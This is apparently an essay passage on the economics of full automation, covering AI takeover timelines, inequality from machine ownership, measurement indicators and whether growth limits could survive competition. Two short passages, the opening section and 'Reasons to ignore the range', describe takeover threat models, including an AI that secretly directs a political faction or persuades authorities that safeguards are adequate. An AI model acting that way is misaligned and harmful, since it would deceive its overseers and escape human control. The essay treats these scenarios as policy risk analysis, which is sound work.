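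On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander combines capability and diffusion in what he calls the point of no return, after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He gives a 25% chance of reaching this point within three years of human-level AI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

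He reaches these figures by loosely combining his other forecasts. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or much stronger AI that has spread to some unknown extent. The first could happen within the intermediate range, as companies and armies hand their work to machines. Extraordinarily persuasive AI might bring the point of no return sooner by convincing people not to resist.

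A period of human-level AI could reduce the danger. Alexander thinks AI no smarter than the best human researchers might work out how to give later systems safe goals, because companies could run millions of copies of it. But if industry were automating during that research, people would be losing physical control of AI. A government that recognised this could encourage AI safety research while limiting how many power stations and weapons factories AI systems ran without human staff. Such limits would achieve little if superintelligence could soon build its own equipment, and they would be premature if automation took fifty years.

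### Who owns the machines

Full automation would also change how people earn a living. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why saving by the rich has not made inequality grow without limit. As the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, just as extra hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, while the hands become more valuable. Robots that could swing the hammers would probably end this effect.

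Evidence from today's economy does not settle whether AI will lead to runaway inequality. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below 1, whereas runaway inequality from capital accumulation requires a value above 1. Those estimates are good grounds for doubting that runaway inequality has begun. But they describe machines that still need workers, so they are weak evidence about an economy where no task needs a person.

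Growiec and colleagues show that the right policy depends on how far automation has gone. If people keep some essential tasks, wages eventually recover their share of income and inequality falls back towards its earlier level. If machines can do everything, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. Ownership of capital is very unequal in the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public shares more than 0.9.

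Recognising the range affects what governments should tax. A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant as AI software's share of income falls towards zero. Taxes on machines would keep working. Governments could pay out the revenue as a universal basic income, or give everyone shares in the capital, known as universal basic capital. People would not be able to sell these shares, because ownership would then become concentrated again.

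Rapid growth makes the difference between the two more important. If a basic income were fixed at 20% of today's average output, and output then doubled every year for five years, it would be worth less than 1% of the new average. The payment would have to rise with the income from capital, and owners would have a reason to lobby against that. Payments from shares would rise automatically. The sums needed could be modest compared with total output, because after the same five doublings, 5% of output would be more than everything the economy produces now.

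Capital can move abroad, so both policies would work better with international agreement. A country whose robots belonged to foreigners would be in a particularly weak position, because much of the income would leave before its government could redistribute it. Binder also warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore the people they govern. This danger is a strong reason to settle who owns the machines while governments still depend on people's work.

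### What to measure

Policymakers who watched only GDP could miss the start of an industrial explosion, and total energy use would also respond late. Cotra and Lee suggest more direct measures. Lee would watch the number, abilities, price and ease of repair of humanoid robots. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so a rapid rise in humanoids would suggest that he was wrong.

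Cotra would count any kind of automation. She wants researchers to map everything needed to make and run AI, from mines to chip factories, and record which steps people still do. They could then estimate how many people AI systems need and track that number over time. She would also like graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many robots manufacturers make.

The most useful figures for growth would be the share of automated factories' output that goes into making more automated factories, and the amount of human work that takes. In another Forethought podcast, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. A rising number of robots would not be enough evidence of this, since many robots, such as those that pack parcels, do not build other robots.

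### Whether slower growth could survive competition

People might prefer slower growth so that laws and safety research could keep up. Binder doubts that this choice, or a worldwide ban on robots, would last. If the United States held back, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the technology. Alexander estimates a 15% chance that talks between the two countries would now produce a well-designed pause, even if Washington wanted one.

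A cautious bloc that started out larger would have some time before a faster-growing rival caught up. If it started with four times its rival's output and grew at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year while the rival grew at 0.8, the rival would take about three and a half years to catch up. The bloc could use those years to negotiate or to withhold chips and equipment. Limits on factories might also be easier to check than limits on software, because inspectors can see mines, power lines and construction sites in satellite images.

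The best time to agree on limits is early in the range, while newcomers still depend on a few foreign suppliers. Export controls lose most of their effect once a rival has factories that can build more factories.

### Reasons to ignore the range

The strongest reason to leave the range out of risk policy is that disaster might come first. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* defines the point of no return as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, and argues that this could easily happen years before growth accelerates. Transforming the economy requires cheap AI, new products and many factories. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run could be far too expensive to replace office workers but still secretly direct a political faction. It might only need to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards were good enough.

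The essay draws a parallel with European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. It also accepts that the point of no return could come after growth accelerates.

The parallel with European dominance is better evidence against tracking GDP than against tracking physical power. That dominance depended on ships, ports and forts, which anyone in 1700 could have counted. But counting robots would not reveal an AI that worked through persuasion. Governments should therefore base safety rules on what AI systems can do, and use industrial measures only for questions about output, ownership and military strength.

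Naming an industrial period between human-level AI and superintelligence might also give officials false comfort, because they may assume they can wait for it to begin before acting. Cotra warns against delaying safeguards until AI is obviously self-sufficient. This mistake is less likely if people treat the range as a level of impact that the world might reach, skip, or pass through after superintelligence already exists.

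Others might object that the category is redundant, and they would be largely right. A government with good forecasts of both AI capability and physical output would learn nothing more from being told that the economy was in the intermediate range. The range's lower edge has no special significance, so no law should take effect just because growth reached 20%. The term is useful mainly because so many forecasts cover only AI capability.

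Forecasts of how capable AI will be and how widely it will be used need to be made together. Alexander's point of no return depends on how capable AI is when it becomes widespread, and separate dates for capability and adoption would not show which combinations were likely. The combinations matter because expert-level AI running most factories calls for different precautions from superintelligence confined to a laboratory.

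Doubts about whether full automation will happen, such as Grilo's, affect how much is worth spending to prepare for it. Mapping the AI supply chain would be cheap and useful even if growth stayed ordinary. A government could also pass a tax on machines that took effect only if wages fell below a set share of national income. Breaking off trade to outgrow a rival would be immediately costly, and would make sense only with much better evidence that industry was about to start doubling.
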